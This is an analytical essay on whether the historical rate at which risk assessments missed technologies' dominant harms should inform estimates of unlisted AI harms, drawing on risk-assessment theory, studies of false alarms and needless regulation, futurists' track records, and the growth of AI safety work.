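# Do Past Failures to Foresee Technology's Harms Apply to AI?

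## Why unlisted harms matter to a risk estimate

A risk assessment estimates how likely a technology or activity is to cause damage, and how much. Analysts build it from a list of things that could go wrong, so it covers only the harms on that list. For some past technologies, the harm that later proved worst was on few or no lists when the technology came into use. Governments, companies and researchers now publish lists of the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, and they disagree about how much those past omissions should lower confidence in the new lists.

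### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment is the usual method for systems in which accidents are rare and severe. It gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and waste management, according to Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Its standard definition of risk comes from two American consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. An analyst answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers fill a table. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of rows:

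R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

In a nuclear plant, a scenario is a chain of events, such as a broken pipe followed by a pump failure and an operator's mistake. Engineers draw these chains as event trees, which branch forward from a first event to its possible outcomes, and fault trees, which work back from a failure to its possible causes. They then combine the parts' failure rates to calculate the chain's probability.

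An analyst can reduce the table to one figure, the expected damage per year, by multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the products. The following example uses an invented plant with three scenarios.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage | Expected damage per year | Probability of this much damage or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 in 100 | €10 million | €100,000 | 1.11% |
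| Fire | 1 in 1,000 | €500 million | €500,000 | 0.11% |
| Explosion | 1 in 10,000 | €20 billion | €2,000,000 | 0.01% |

The expected damage is €2.6 million a year. Kaplan and Garrick warned against treating that sum as the risk, because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. They preferred the last column, which distinguishes the two and which an analyst can plot as a curve.

Now suppose that nobody lists the explosion. The total falls to €600,000, less than a quarter of the true figure. No probability and no damage can be negative, so an extra row can raise the sum or leave it alone, and never lower it. The sum over an incomplete list is therefore a lower bound on the expected damage. (This assumes correct figures in the rows that are there. An analyst who badly overrates the fire may land above the truth by accident.)

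The plant's managers would be unlikely to notice the gap. Removing the explosion lowers the yearly probability of any accident only from 1.11 to 1.10 per cent. The plant has about a 72 per cent chance of going thirty years without an accident whether or not the explosion is possible, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the list is complete.

Real omissions can be this large. The NASA-funded *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares two sets of risk estimates for earlier Space Shuttle flights. The first came from a late risk model that included what engineers had learned from the losses of Challenger and Columbia, and the second was what the model would have given without those lessons. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the risk of losing the crew was about five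 times what a detailed assessment at the time would have shown. The paper also compares the record for nuclear reactors, three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, with the one in 20,000 that the American Reactor Safety Study predicted in 1975.

The reactor comparison is based on only three accidents, and it compares a prediction for American plants with a world total that includes Chernobyl. The category "unknown and underappreciated" also includes scenarios that analysts had listed but given too low a probability, so neither ratio measures only the effect of omitted scenarios.

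### Completeness uncertainty

*Completeness uncertainty* is doubt about a risk estimate that comes from scenarios the analysis leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), separates it from two kinds of uncertainty about the scenarios the analysis includes. "Parameter uncertainty" is doubt about the numbers in the model, such as the failure rate of a pump. "Model uncertainty" is doubt about which of several competing descriptions is right, for instance of how a pump's seals behave when cooling stops.

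Drouin and colleagues divide the omissions into known and unknown. Known omissions can arise because a plant's owner has no earthquake study, or lacks the budget to study fires that an earthquake would start. Analysts also often leave out ageing and organisational failings because they have not agreed on how to model them. They can test a known omission with bounding analysis, which means making pessimistic assumptions about the missing item and checking whether it would matter even then. This works only for something the analyst can name, so the manual relies on other protections against unknown omissions, such as safety margins, which are strength or capacity beyond what the calculations require.

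In a conference address near the end of his career, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) returned to the subject and called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He attributed it largely to choice, saying that engineers know how to make fuller assessments but do not make them because regulations do not require it. His examples were land contamination, sabotage, and accidents at several reactors on one site. More diligence would fix these known omissions, but it would do much less about scenarios nobody has thought of.

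Kaplan and Garrick gave two replies to that harder case in their 1981 paper. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had argued that they would never trust its result, because the list of possible accidents is endless and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick answered first that the analysis of every alternative to a reactor also relies on a finite list, so the objection cannot by itself favour one option over another. That is right if the omissions are about equally large on both sides. But a technology in long use has had time to reveal its harms and a new one has not, so the objection can count more against the new one.

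Their second reply was to add a row to the table, labelled "other", for every scenario not listed elsewhere. This makes the list logically complete. Analysts can then answer "what about the things you have not thought of?" by estimating the probability of that row with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in. They always have one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in the "other" row has happened yet, or it would have a row of its own. That is weak evidence when disasters are rare, as with the invented plant. To get a better estimate, an analyst has to look at how often the lists for other technologies left something out.

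### Terms for counting what lists leave out

An *unlisted harm* is one that is not on any published risk list at a stated date and level of detail. The *dominant harm* of a technology is the harm or few harms that account for most of its total damage over a stated period. The *unlisted share* is the expected fraction of total harm that comes from unlisted harms. This share can be large even when a list includes nearly every harm, because the missing one may be dominant. In the invented plant, where the explosion is the dominant harm, the unlisted share is 77 per cent if only the explosion is missing from the list, and under 4 per cent if only the leak is.

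This is why the *miss rate* counts only dominant harms. It is the share of dominant harms that were unlisted when the technology was introduced. If historians examined ten technologies with one dominant harm each, and found that four of those harms were not on any list from the time, the miss rate would be 40 per cent.

People often cite the *false alarm rate* instead, which is the share of warnings that proved wrong. It doesn't directly measure the miss rate, which is a fraction of harms rather than of warnings. Suppose that critics of a new machine issue a hundred warnings and ninety prove wrong. The machine's dominant harm may be among the ten they correctly predicted, or it may be one they never mentioned.

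An analyst who applies a miss rate from old technologies to a new one needs a *reference class*, a group of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. The choice is rarely obvious, even for routine equipment. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017) gives the example of an offshore installation that has had many small leaks but never a large one. Industry statistics might show two large leaks per hundred installation-years. An analyst who considers how well those data fit this installation may settle on five, and choosing different comparable installations, or different incidents to count, would change the estimate again. The possible reference classes for AI differ more widely, since an analyst could compare it with reactors, medicines, industrial chemicals or the internet.

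The starting probability, which an analyst assigns before considering evidence specific to the case, is called a *prior*. When Kaplan and Garrick estimate how often a turbine will shut down at one power plant, they base the prior on general engineering knowledge and the experience of similar plants, then revise it using the plant's own record. For AI, an analyst would base the prior on the miss rate of past technologies, then revise it using facts about AI. Two such facts come up constantly. One is *organised anticipation*, meaning paid, deliberate work to identify a technology's harms before or during its introduction. The other is *open-endedness*, the lack of a fixed purpose or set of uses from which analysts could work out the possible failures.

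### Three different failures

Writers who call a harm "unforeseen" may mean that nobody had thought of it. They may also mean that somebody had described it, in a laboratory memo or a specialist journal, but it was not on any list that decision-makers used, or that it was on their list and they did nothing.

In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, the risk researcher Terje Aven (2015) draws a similar division among "black swans", extreme events that are surprising given what someone knows or believes. He separates events unknown to everyone, events known to others but not to the people making the assessment, and events they judged too improbable to take seriously. The first two kinds match the first two failures above. With the third, an analyst may remove the scenario from the list, so that decision-makers never see it, or may keep it with a tiny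 probability, in which case the list is sound but the estimate is wrong.

A harm counts as a miss if nobody had thought of it, but not if it was listed and neglected, because a longer list would not have helped. The remedy for neglect is money, law or political will. In the middle case, where someone had given a warning, the harm counts as unlisted if the warning never got beyond a memo or a technical article, and as listed if it appeared on a published risk list, even one that officials did not read. From the same cases, a historian who counts all three kinds of failure as misses will report a much higher rate than one who counts only the first.

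The conditions for the middle failure already exist in AI. Wisakanto and colleagues observe that developers' evaluations, which test whether a system could cause harm, use a limited set of harm scenarios chosen in advance. A danger may be familiar in the research literature and still be absent from the tests a company uses to decide whether to release a model.

### How detailed an entry has to be

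Every scenario in a risk assessment is a category. Kaplan and Garrick point out that "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with somewhat different damage. Anyone can make a list look complete by widening its categories, and "other" is the widest category possible. On a list of AI harms, "misuse" covers almost anything a person might do with a system to hurt someone else, which is far broader than a single kind of fraud, such as a caller cloning a director's voice to persuade a clerk to release a payment.

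The miss rate depends on how specific a prediction must be to count. If broad headings such as "misuse" and "accident" count, the miss rate for AI will be close to zero whatever happens. If a prediction must give the exact mechanism, the rate will approach 100 per cent, since hardly anyone predicts a disaster in every detail. The space shuttle Columbia was destroyed because insulating foam broke off its external tank and punctured the leading edge of a wing. The entry "damage during launch" would have covered this, but it would also have covered many other kinds of damage.

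Wisakanto and colleagues criticize AI companies' safety policies for sorting complicated dangers into a few coarse categories, because this makes unexpected risks harder to detect. More detailed scenarios exist, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that the public ones tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and seldom trace the whole path from the source of danger to the damage.

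A reasonable standard is that an entry should be specific enough for an analyst to assign it a probability and for an engineer or a regulator to choose a safeguard. "Misuse" is too broad, but "fraud by synthetic voice" is specific enough, even if it doesn't say who is impersonated or deceived. The same standard must apply to old technologies and to AI. If historians expect the first makers of a chemical to have predicted the exact disease it caused, but credit AI researchers for naming a broad category of harm, AI's harms will look well foreseen only because the standard was looser.

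### The question

Once we choose a date, a level of detail and a set of past technologies, we can calculate the share of their dominant harms that were unlisted when the technologies were introduced. Should the probability that AI's dominant harm is missing from today's lists be lower than this miss rate, higher, or left open?

One answer is that the rate of unlisted harms should be lower for AI than for past technologies, because researchers have studied AI's dangers in advance and in an organised way. A second is that it should be higher, because AI has no fixed use from which to predict its failures and spreads too fast for the lists of harms to keep up. The third is that no past rate applies to AI, because no group of earlier technologies resembles it closely enough to serve as a reference class.

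## What the record of past technologies measures

The three answers differ over what to do with a miss rate from past technologies, but all three depend on finding one. The usual evidence comes from a few famous technologies and several studies of warnings and forecasts, and most of it measures something other than a miss rate.

### Four general-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use for many different purposes. Coal-fired steam power was an early example, and its main harm could be considered either coal smoke or global warming. Londoners were complaining about coal smoke centuries before James Watt improved the steam engine, but nobody in Watt's time predicted global warming.

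Electricity's direct dangers are shock and fire, and newspapers reported both in the 1880s, while cities were still putting up their first power lines. Burning fuel in power stations probably does more harm, and a historian could attribute that harm either to electricity or to coal.

Crashes are probably the car's main harm, killing more than a million people a year worldwide. Legislators were already thinking about collisions two decades before the first petrol car, when a British law of 1865 required somebody to walk ahead of steam-powered road vehicles.

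Nobody can yet say with confidence what the internet's main harm is. Fraud, hacking and the effects of social media are all candidates, and people may have foreseen some of these better than others.

These verdicts rest on familiar history, and a proper search of what people published at the time could change any of them. They also don't yield a single miss rate. Excluding the internet, the rate is zero out of three if coal's dominant harm is smoke, and one out of three if it is warming. The latter probably rises to two out of three if a hit also requires somebody to have foreseen the scale of road deaths.

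### How the coding rule changes the result

The same facts about global warming can support very different verdicts on whether it was foreseen. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air*, published the first calculation of how much carbon dioxide contributes to the greenhouse effect. The history of science magazine Distillations calls his estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide remarkably close to that of current models, which suggest a rise of 5.5 to 9°F (about 3 to 5°C). A historian who asks only whether a scientist had worked out the physical effect would conclude that global warming was foreseen.

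But Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages, and he did not predict in his paper that burning coal would heat the planet. By 1904, according to NASA Earth Observatory, he had recognised that industry might noticeably change the amount of carbon dioxide in the air within a few centuries. He came to think this would be good for people, bringing milder climates and more food. In a popular book of 1908, he wrote that "we may hope to enjoy ages with more equable and better climates".

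An American newspaper, the *Selma Morning Times*, had already described warming from coal as a harm in October 1902. Its "Hint to Coal Consumers" called Arrhenius's idea a new theory of human extinction, according to the Zinn Education Project's *Chemist Warns Burning Coal May Lead to Boiling Earth*. But a newspaper item is not a list of risks, and most scientists dismissed the idea of warming from coal until about 1960.

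| What counts as a hit | Verdict on warming from coal |
|---|---|
| A scientist had calculated the physical effect by 1900 | Hit |
| That scientist had described it as harmful | Miss |
| Any publication had described it as harmful by 1910 | Hit |
| Most scientists took it seriously by 1950 | Miss |
| Somebody had described it when steam engines came into use | Miss |

The last row is the closest to the definition of a miss, which refers to the lists made when a technology was introduced. It also sets the strictest standard for the people of the time. Watt's contemporaries lacked the physics to predict the greenhouse effect, so they could not have listed it, however careful they were. A historian might reasonably choose a later date, when the science existed and most of the coal was still in the ground. But the historian has to use the same rule for choosing the date for every technology in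 the sample, because picking a convenient date for each one could produce almost any miss rate.

### Studies of public alarms

Researchers seeking more than a few famous examples have usually started with the news. In the 1970s the American researcher Edward Lawless and his team looked for episodes since the Second World War in which press reports about a technology had alarmed part of the public. They found more than 200 and chose 45 to study in detail. Lawless published these studies as a book in 1977. The team intended the 45 to be representative but did not follow fixed selection criteria closely.

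They also deliberately excluded transport accidents and industrial fires, which they considered too routine, along with mine disasters and other workplace dangers. These exclusions are serious for anyone studying missed harms, because leaving out transport accidents removes what is probably the car's main harm. The sample also could not include harms that no journalist reported, which are the cases a miss rate is meant to count.

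A generation later, Allan Mazur re-examined 31 of Lawless's cases in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) to see which warnings had held up. The warnings concerned health risks from technologies such as fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons tests and the contraceptive pill. Mazur chose old cases because scientists had since learned enough to change the verdict on many of them. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to a review of the book in the magazine *Resources*.

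That is a false alarm rate of 42 per cent. The figure is rough, because even a random sample of 31 would leave a margin of error running from about 25 to 60 per cent, and this sample was not random. It still contradicts the common belief that nearly all warnings about new technology prove wrong.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated true warnings from false ones at the start. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings that appeared alone were also true more often than those that appeared amid other health scares. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true.

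These signs indicate only probabilities. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* had neither of the good signs. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers still remembered a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Her case also shows that one warning can contain several claims. Critics of DDT said that it caused cancer in people and that it harmed wildlife, so a researcher who must give the warning a single verdict has to decide which claim matters.

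### Studies of needless regulation

Other researchers have counted mistakes by governments, as part of a debate over the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious suspected harm before the proof is complete. Critics say the principle leads to rules against dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested this by collecting every alleged example they could find. They searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases.

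In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a regulator had taken action, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the suspected risk was not there. They set high confidence at 67 per cent or more. For evidence, they relied first on reviews by international scientific bodies, then on reviews by national bodies, and on individual papers only when they found neither.

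Four of the 88 cases passed. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize against a blight that did not return. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin because officials wrongly believed the artificial sweetener caused cancer in people. American regulators were also slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

The fourth case was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole American population. About 40 million people out of 200 million were vaccinated before the programme ended, and no epidemic occurred. The vaccination campaign led to some deaths.

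Somebody had already called each of the 88 cases an overreaction, so they are not a representative sample of warnings, and four out of 88 is not a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The four include swine flu and maize blight, which are natural diseases rather than harms of a technology. Most of the 88 came from a few books, including Mazur's, so the two studies are not independent.

Of the other 84 cases, only about a third were real risks by Hansen and Tickner's criteria. In another third, including the suspected link between mobile phones and brain tumours, they considered the evidence still too uncertain to judge. If all of these undecided cases proved harmless, the number of false positives would rise from four to about 33, or 38 per cent of the total.

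The remaining cases failed to qualify as false positives for other reasons. Some people feared that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella caused autism, but large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner do not count this as a false positive, because no government stopped using the vaccine. The warning would be a false alarm by Mazur's standard, which depends on whether a warning was true.

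Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the team had counted risks as real on evidence that did not demonstrate any harm. For example, he thought they had taken regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proof of cause. They had also counted a risk as real because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure. These criteria, he argued, could let even a nonexistent risk pass as real, which might explain why the team had found so few false positives.

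Cox has a point, because the count depends a good deal on what qualifies as a "real" risk. Critics had called acid rain a minor threat to American forests. In 1996 a US government research programme reported damage to some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states, but no known harm to most others. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk. Someone who thought the original warnings had predicted far wider destruction could call it a partial false alarm. Cox does not give a corrected number, however, so the objection leaves the true figure uncertain without showing that it is high.

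### A collection of ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies, called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. Every case in the first volume, published in 2001, was a "false negative", meaning a hazard that was treated as safe and later proved harmful. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for the second volume to fill that gap.

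The EEA uses "false negative" for cases in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Such a case counts as a miss only if the warning never reached a published risk list, and a historian would have to check each case in the EEA's volume to find out which warnings reached one. No case in the volume could show a harm that nobody had thought of, because a case needed a warning to be included.

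Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, but their cases do not support a numerical comparison. The EEA's editors looked for ignored warnings, the critics of regulation looked for needless rules, and neither group sampled from a common set of cases. The EEA's first volume does show that a correct warning can be ignored.

### How accurate futurists have been

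Other evidence concerns futurists, who predict technology decades ahead. In 1967 two of the best known, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade the list, as Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The experts gave high marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and low ones to human hibernation. By their average ratings, about 45 per cent of the forecasts had come true.

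Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the list, so Muehlhauser considers them hugely overconfident. He is less sure how good 45 per cent is. Nobody polled other experts on the same 100 items in 1967, so there is no baseline to show which forecasts were obvious at the time.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports a test of predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to answer people who doubt that anyone can foresee such things. He chose the three because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. A research firm, Arb, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored the ones it found.

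Among predictions made at least thirty years ahead that had a clear outcome, Asimov was right 44 per cent of the time, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent. On those the scorers considered difficult, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein 1 out of 17.

Karnofsky concludes from this that thoughtful people can make interesting long-range predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. That seems fair for Asimov and Clarke, but the scores depend heavily on who grades them. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, while a sceptic who checked the list of predictions behind that claim put the figure at 7 per cent. Other assessors, whose work Karnofsky summarises, found that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were right about as often as wrong, and that those for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right.

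Most of these predictions were about what engineers would build, not about the damage it would do. In a forum post called *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impression, based on wide reading rather than measurement, that past futurists judged technical feasibility fairly well but showed little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences. If he is right, accuracy about inventions is a poor guide to accuracy about harms, because a technology's worst harm often depends on how people come to use it.

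A reader of the post complained that failing to predict something at all was the more serious failure, and gave home computers and the web as examples. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 story. A third pointed out that magazines had printed so much science fiction that one could find a match for almost any invention. A historian who searches old publications for mentions of a harm has the same problem. If the library is large enough, someone will have mentioned nearly every harm, and the miss rate will fall towards zero even though nobody at the time was better prepared. This is a good reason to count only published risk lists.

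### Why a miss rate needs a sample of harms

Weather forecasters can calculate both their false alarm rate and their miss rate because meteorologists record tornadoes whether or not anybody predicted them. In the United States, forecasters issue warnings for about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, and roughly three in four of their warnings are false alarms. These rates give the following counts for every 100 tornadoes.

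| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 70 | 210 |
| No warning | 30 | not counted |

In the top row, 210 of the 280 warnings were wrong, a false alarm rate of 75 per cent. In the left column, 30 of the 100 tornadoes arrived without a warning, a miss rate of 30 per cent. The two rates share only the 70 correct warnings, so knowing one is not enough to calculate the other. Forecasters could reduce false alarms by issuing fewer warnings, but they would then miss more tornadoes.

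Lawless, Mazur, and Hansen and his colleagues studied only cases in the top row, which began with an alarm, as did the people who graded futurists' predictions. The first EEA volume covers only part of the top left cell, the correct warnings that people ignored. None of these studies covers the bottom left cell, which contains the misses.

To measure how often people fail to foresee a technology's main harm, a historian would need to start with technologies chosen by a rule unrelated to how badly they turned out, such as the best-selling products of a given decade. The historian would then identify each one's main harm from records of deaths, illness or financial loss, and only afterward check whether risk lists from the time of its introduction included that harm. Starting with well-known chemical and medical disasters would overstate the miss rate, because those cases are well known partly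 because they surprised people.

To apply the same test to inventions, a researcher could list the most important innovations of the 33 years after Kahn and Wiener made their 100 forecasts and count how many were among them, rather than count how many of the forecasts came true. The internet might count under their entry for cheap, high-capacity communication around the world and in homes and businesses. That depends on how specific an entry has to be, a question that also arises with "misuse" on a list of AI harms.

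### The technopanic argument

People who consider today's fears about technology exaggerated often point to earlier fears that came to nothing. When bicycles became popular in the 1890s, some writers linked them to insanity, especially in women, and doctors warned female riders about "bicycle face", a weary expression with shadows under the eyes. Walter's *There's More to Technophobia Than the Fear of Technology* gives this as one example from a long history of resistance to inventions.

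In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2012) applies the argument to the internet. He defines a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic reaction to new media or technology, especially when young people use it. He sees the same pattern in earlier alarms about dime novels, comic books, films, rock music and video games. In each case, someone describes a frightening outcome, claims it will follow unless the government acts, and concludes that the government must act. Thierer replies that the evidence for the causal claim is often weak, that people react differently to the same material, and that education or parental supervision may work better than a ban.

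He applies this to fears about online child safety, privacy and cyberattacks. Officials and commentators had warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor" and a "cyber 9/11", and he objects that they were comparing computer intrusions with events that killed many people. He found no evidence that the internet was causing society greater problems than earlier technologies had.

Thierer may be right about many of these alarms, and his questions are good ones to ask about a new warning. But his list of past panics cannot be used to calculate a false alarm rate. An episode is called a "panic" because someone has judged the fear excessive, so fears that proved correct are not on the list. Scientific American contrasts tractors, which gave farmers little to fear, with thalidomide, which did cause birth defects. Bauer, in *Technophobia*, makes the related complaint that the word "technophobia" treats people's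 reactions to inventions as symptoms of an illness. Mazur's sample did not select for mistaken fears in this way, and most of its warnings were valid.

The list also doesn't help establish the miss rate. To find out whether people in the 1890s had missed the bicycle's dominant harm, a historian would have to look at the injuries cyclists later suffered and check whether anyone had listed them.

False alarms may still affect misses indirectly. Thierer argues that technopanics often draw attention away from more serious risks. If so, many bad warnings could leave a dominant harm unexamined. But people who warn freely, as tornado forecasters do, are also more likely to include that harm among their warnings. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether anyone later separates the serious warnings from the rest.

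### How prevention changes the record

The left column of the tornado table has a further complication for technology. A tornado warning can't stop the tornado, but a warning about a product can lead a government to ban it or a company to redesign it. The warning then reduces or prevents the harms people foresaw, but not the ones they missed.

Suppose ten technologies would each cause one unit of damage if nobody took precautions. People foresee the main harm of six and miss the other four, so the miss rate is 40 per cent. Precautions cut the damage from the six foreseen harms by 75 per cent, from 6 units to 1.5. The four unforeseen harms still cause 4 units, which is 73 per cent of the 5.5 units of total damage. Someone who looked only at the damage that occurred would think foresight had failed nearly three-quarters of the time.

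If *m* is the miss rate and *c* is the fraction by which precautions cut the foreseen harms, then

unlisted share = m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − c))

The table shows what happens as people foresee more harms and as their precautions improve.

| Harms foreseen | Cut in foreseen harms | Foreseen damage | Unlisted damage | Total | Unlisted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | none | 6 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
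| 6 of 10 | 75% | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 73% |
| 8 of 10 | 75% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 8 of 10 | 95% | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | 83% |

Foreseeing eight harms instead of six lowers both the total damage and the unlisted share. Better precautions against those eight lower the total again but raise the share to 83 per cent, because most of the remaining damage comes from the two harms nobody listed. The last row therefore has the highest unlisted share in the table and the lowest total damage. A high share alone doesn't show whether foresight was poor or prevention was very good.

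A historian who knows the unlisted share, *s*, can calculate the miss rate, *m*, only by estimating *c*, the fraction by which precautions cut foreseen harms. The formula then becomes m = s(1 − c) / (1 − sc). With an unlisted share of 73 per cent, the miss rate is 73 per cent if precautions did nothing, 40 per cent if they cut foreseen harms by 75 per cent, and about 12 per cent if they cut them by 95 per cent.

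The bias can be even larger if the historian studies only disasters big enough to be famous. In the second row of the table, each foreseen harm has shrunk to a quarter of a unit. If the historian's threshold is half a unit, the sample includes only the four unlisted harms, which gives an apparent miss rate of 100 per cent. A researcher who starts from warnings would find six predicted disasters that did not happen, and might record six false alarms. In both cases, people had foreseen six of the ten harms and prevented most of the damage from those six.

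Precautions on this scale do occur. Nautilus reports that deaths from weather disasters have fallen by a factor of three in recent decades, or 67 per cent. The World Meteorological Organization attributes the fall to better disaster management and more early warning systems. But the first EEA volume consists of cases in which a warning led to no preventive action, so *c* was zero while the inaction lasted. The average for technology must lie between these values, and none of the studies of alarms or regulation estimates it.

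The "millennium bug" shows how hard it can be to tell a prevented harm from a false alarm. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that these programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked. Others concluded that the danger had been imaginary, because countries that had spent little also had few problems. A historian who sampled only large disasters would leave out this case, which is not a failure to foresee harm under either interpretation.

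Prevention can also make past foresight look better than it was, when people discover a harm late but still in time to limit it. Damage to the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, is an example. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safe replacements for the poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published the warning that CFCs would break down ozone. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and Mazur notes that scientists now broadly accept that the warning was right. The case is a miss because the harm was not listed when CFCs were introduced. But the later warning came early enough to prevent much of the damage, so a historian who ranks technologies by the harm they actually caused might leave CFCs out, which would remove a miss from the record.

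## The case that history overstates the problem for AI

When CFCs went on sale, no environmental agency existed to investigate how they might affect the air. AI's situation looks different, because well over a thousand people now study its harms, and the first warnings came decades before anyone had built a capable system.

This difference is the basis of an argument that history overstates the problem:

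1. People missed the dominant harms of past technologies largely because few of them were looking.
2. Many people are looking for AI's harms, and they began early.
3. More searching finds more harms, so people should miss a smaller share of dominant harms with AI than they did in the past.

On this view, the past miss rate is an upper bound for AI. If that rate were 40 per cent, an analyst could put the probability that AI's dominant harm is unlisted at 40 per cent or less.

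Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, made the claim about early attention in a CBS News interview, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* He said he had seen more people worried about AI, earlier in its life cycle, than about any other technology, and that this made him optimistic. In the same answer, also reported by Fortune (2023), he said AI seemed to be developing faster than social institutions could adapt. He did not explain why people missed past harms or mention an upper bound. Those steps are a reconstruction of the strongest case for his optimism.

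### The early warnings

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the dangers AI poses to whole societies, traces the first warnings to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned that machines might outthink people and take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about how hard it is to make sure that the purpose people put into a machine is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines could improve itself very quickly, and that people might lose control of it.

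These warnings came early. Turing gave his more than 70 years before ChatGPT appeared, whereas chemists published the ozone warning more than 40 years after CFCs went on sale. But all three men were writing about loss of control, which is only one kind of harm. Turing's warning is also too broad to help an engineer choose a safeguard. Wiener's is more useful because he identified a specific fault, a badly chosen goal, that engineers can try to test for.

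### How many people are looking

Organised work came much later and has grown quickly. By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. The count leaves out many university researchers and Chinese groups, and includes some people who work partly on other subjects. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of those accepted at the three main machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3 per cent at the two held so far in 2026.

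Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to grant-makers, gives figures for AI safety funding in 2025 that add up to about $566 million. Some of these are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice. The total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of it, and is allocating $1 billion to AI and other catastrophic risks in 2026.

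Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collect published lists of AI risks in an online database, the MIT AI Risk Repository. It had about 770 entries from 43 lists in August 2024 and over 1,700 from 74 lists by December 2025 (*Repository Update*, 2025). Many entries describe the same harm in different words, so the number of distinct harms is smaller.

Other groups record harms that have already happened. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), editors at the AI Incident Database, a public archive, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had collected about 17,600 incidents and hazards by September 2026. These archives can't show that anyone foresaw a harm, but they may record a new one while it is still small.

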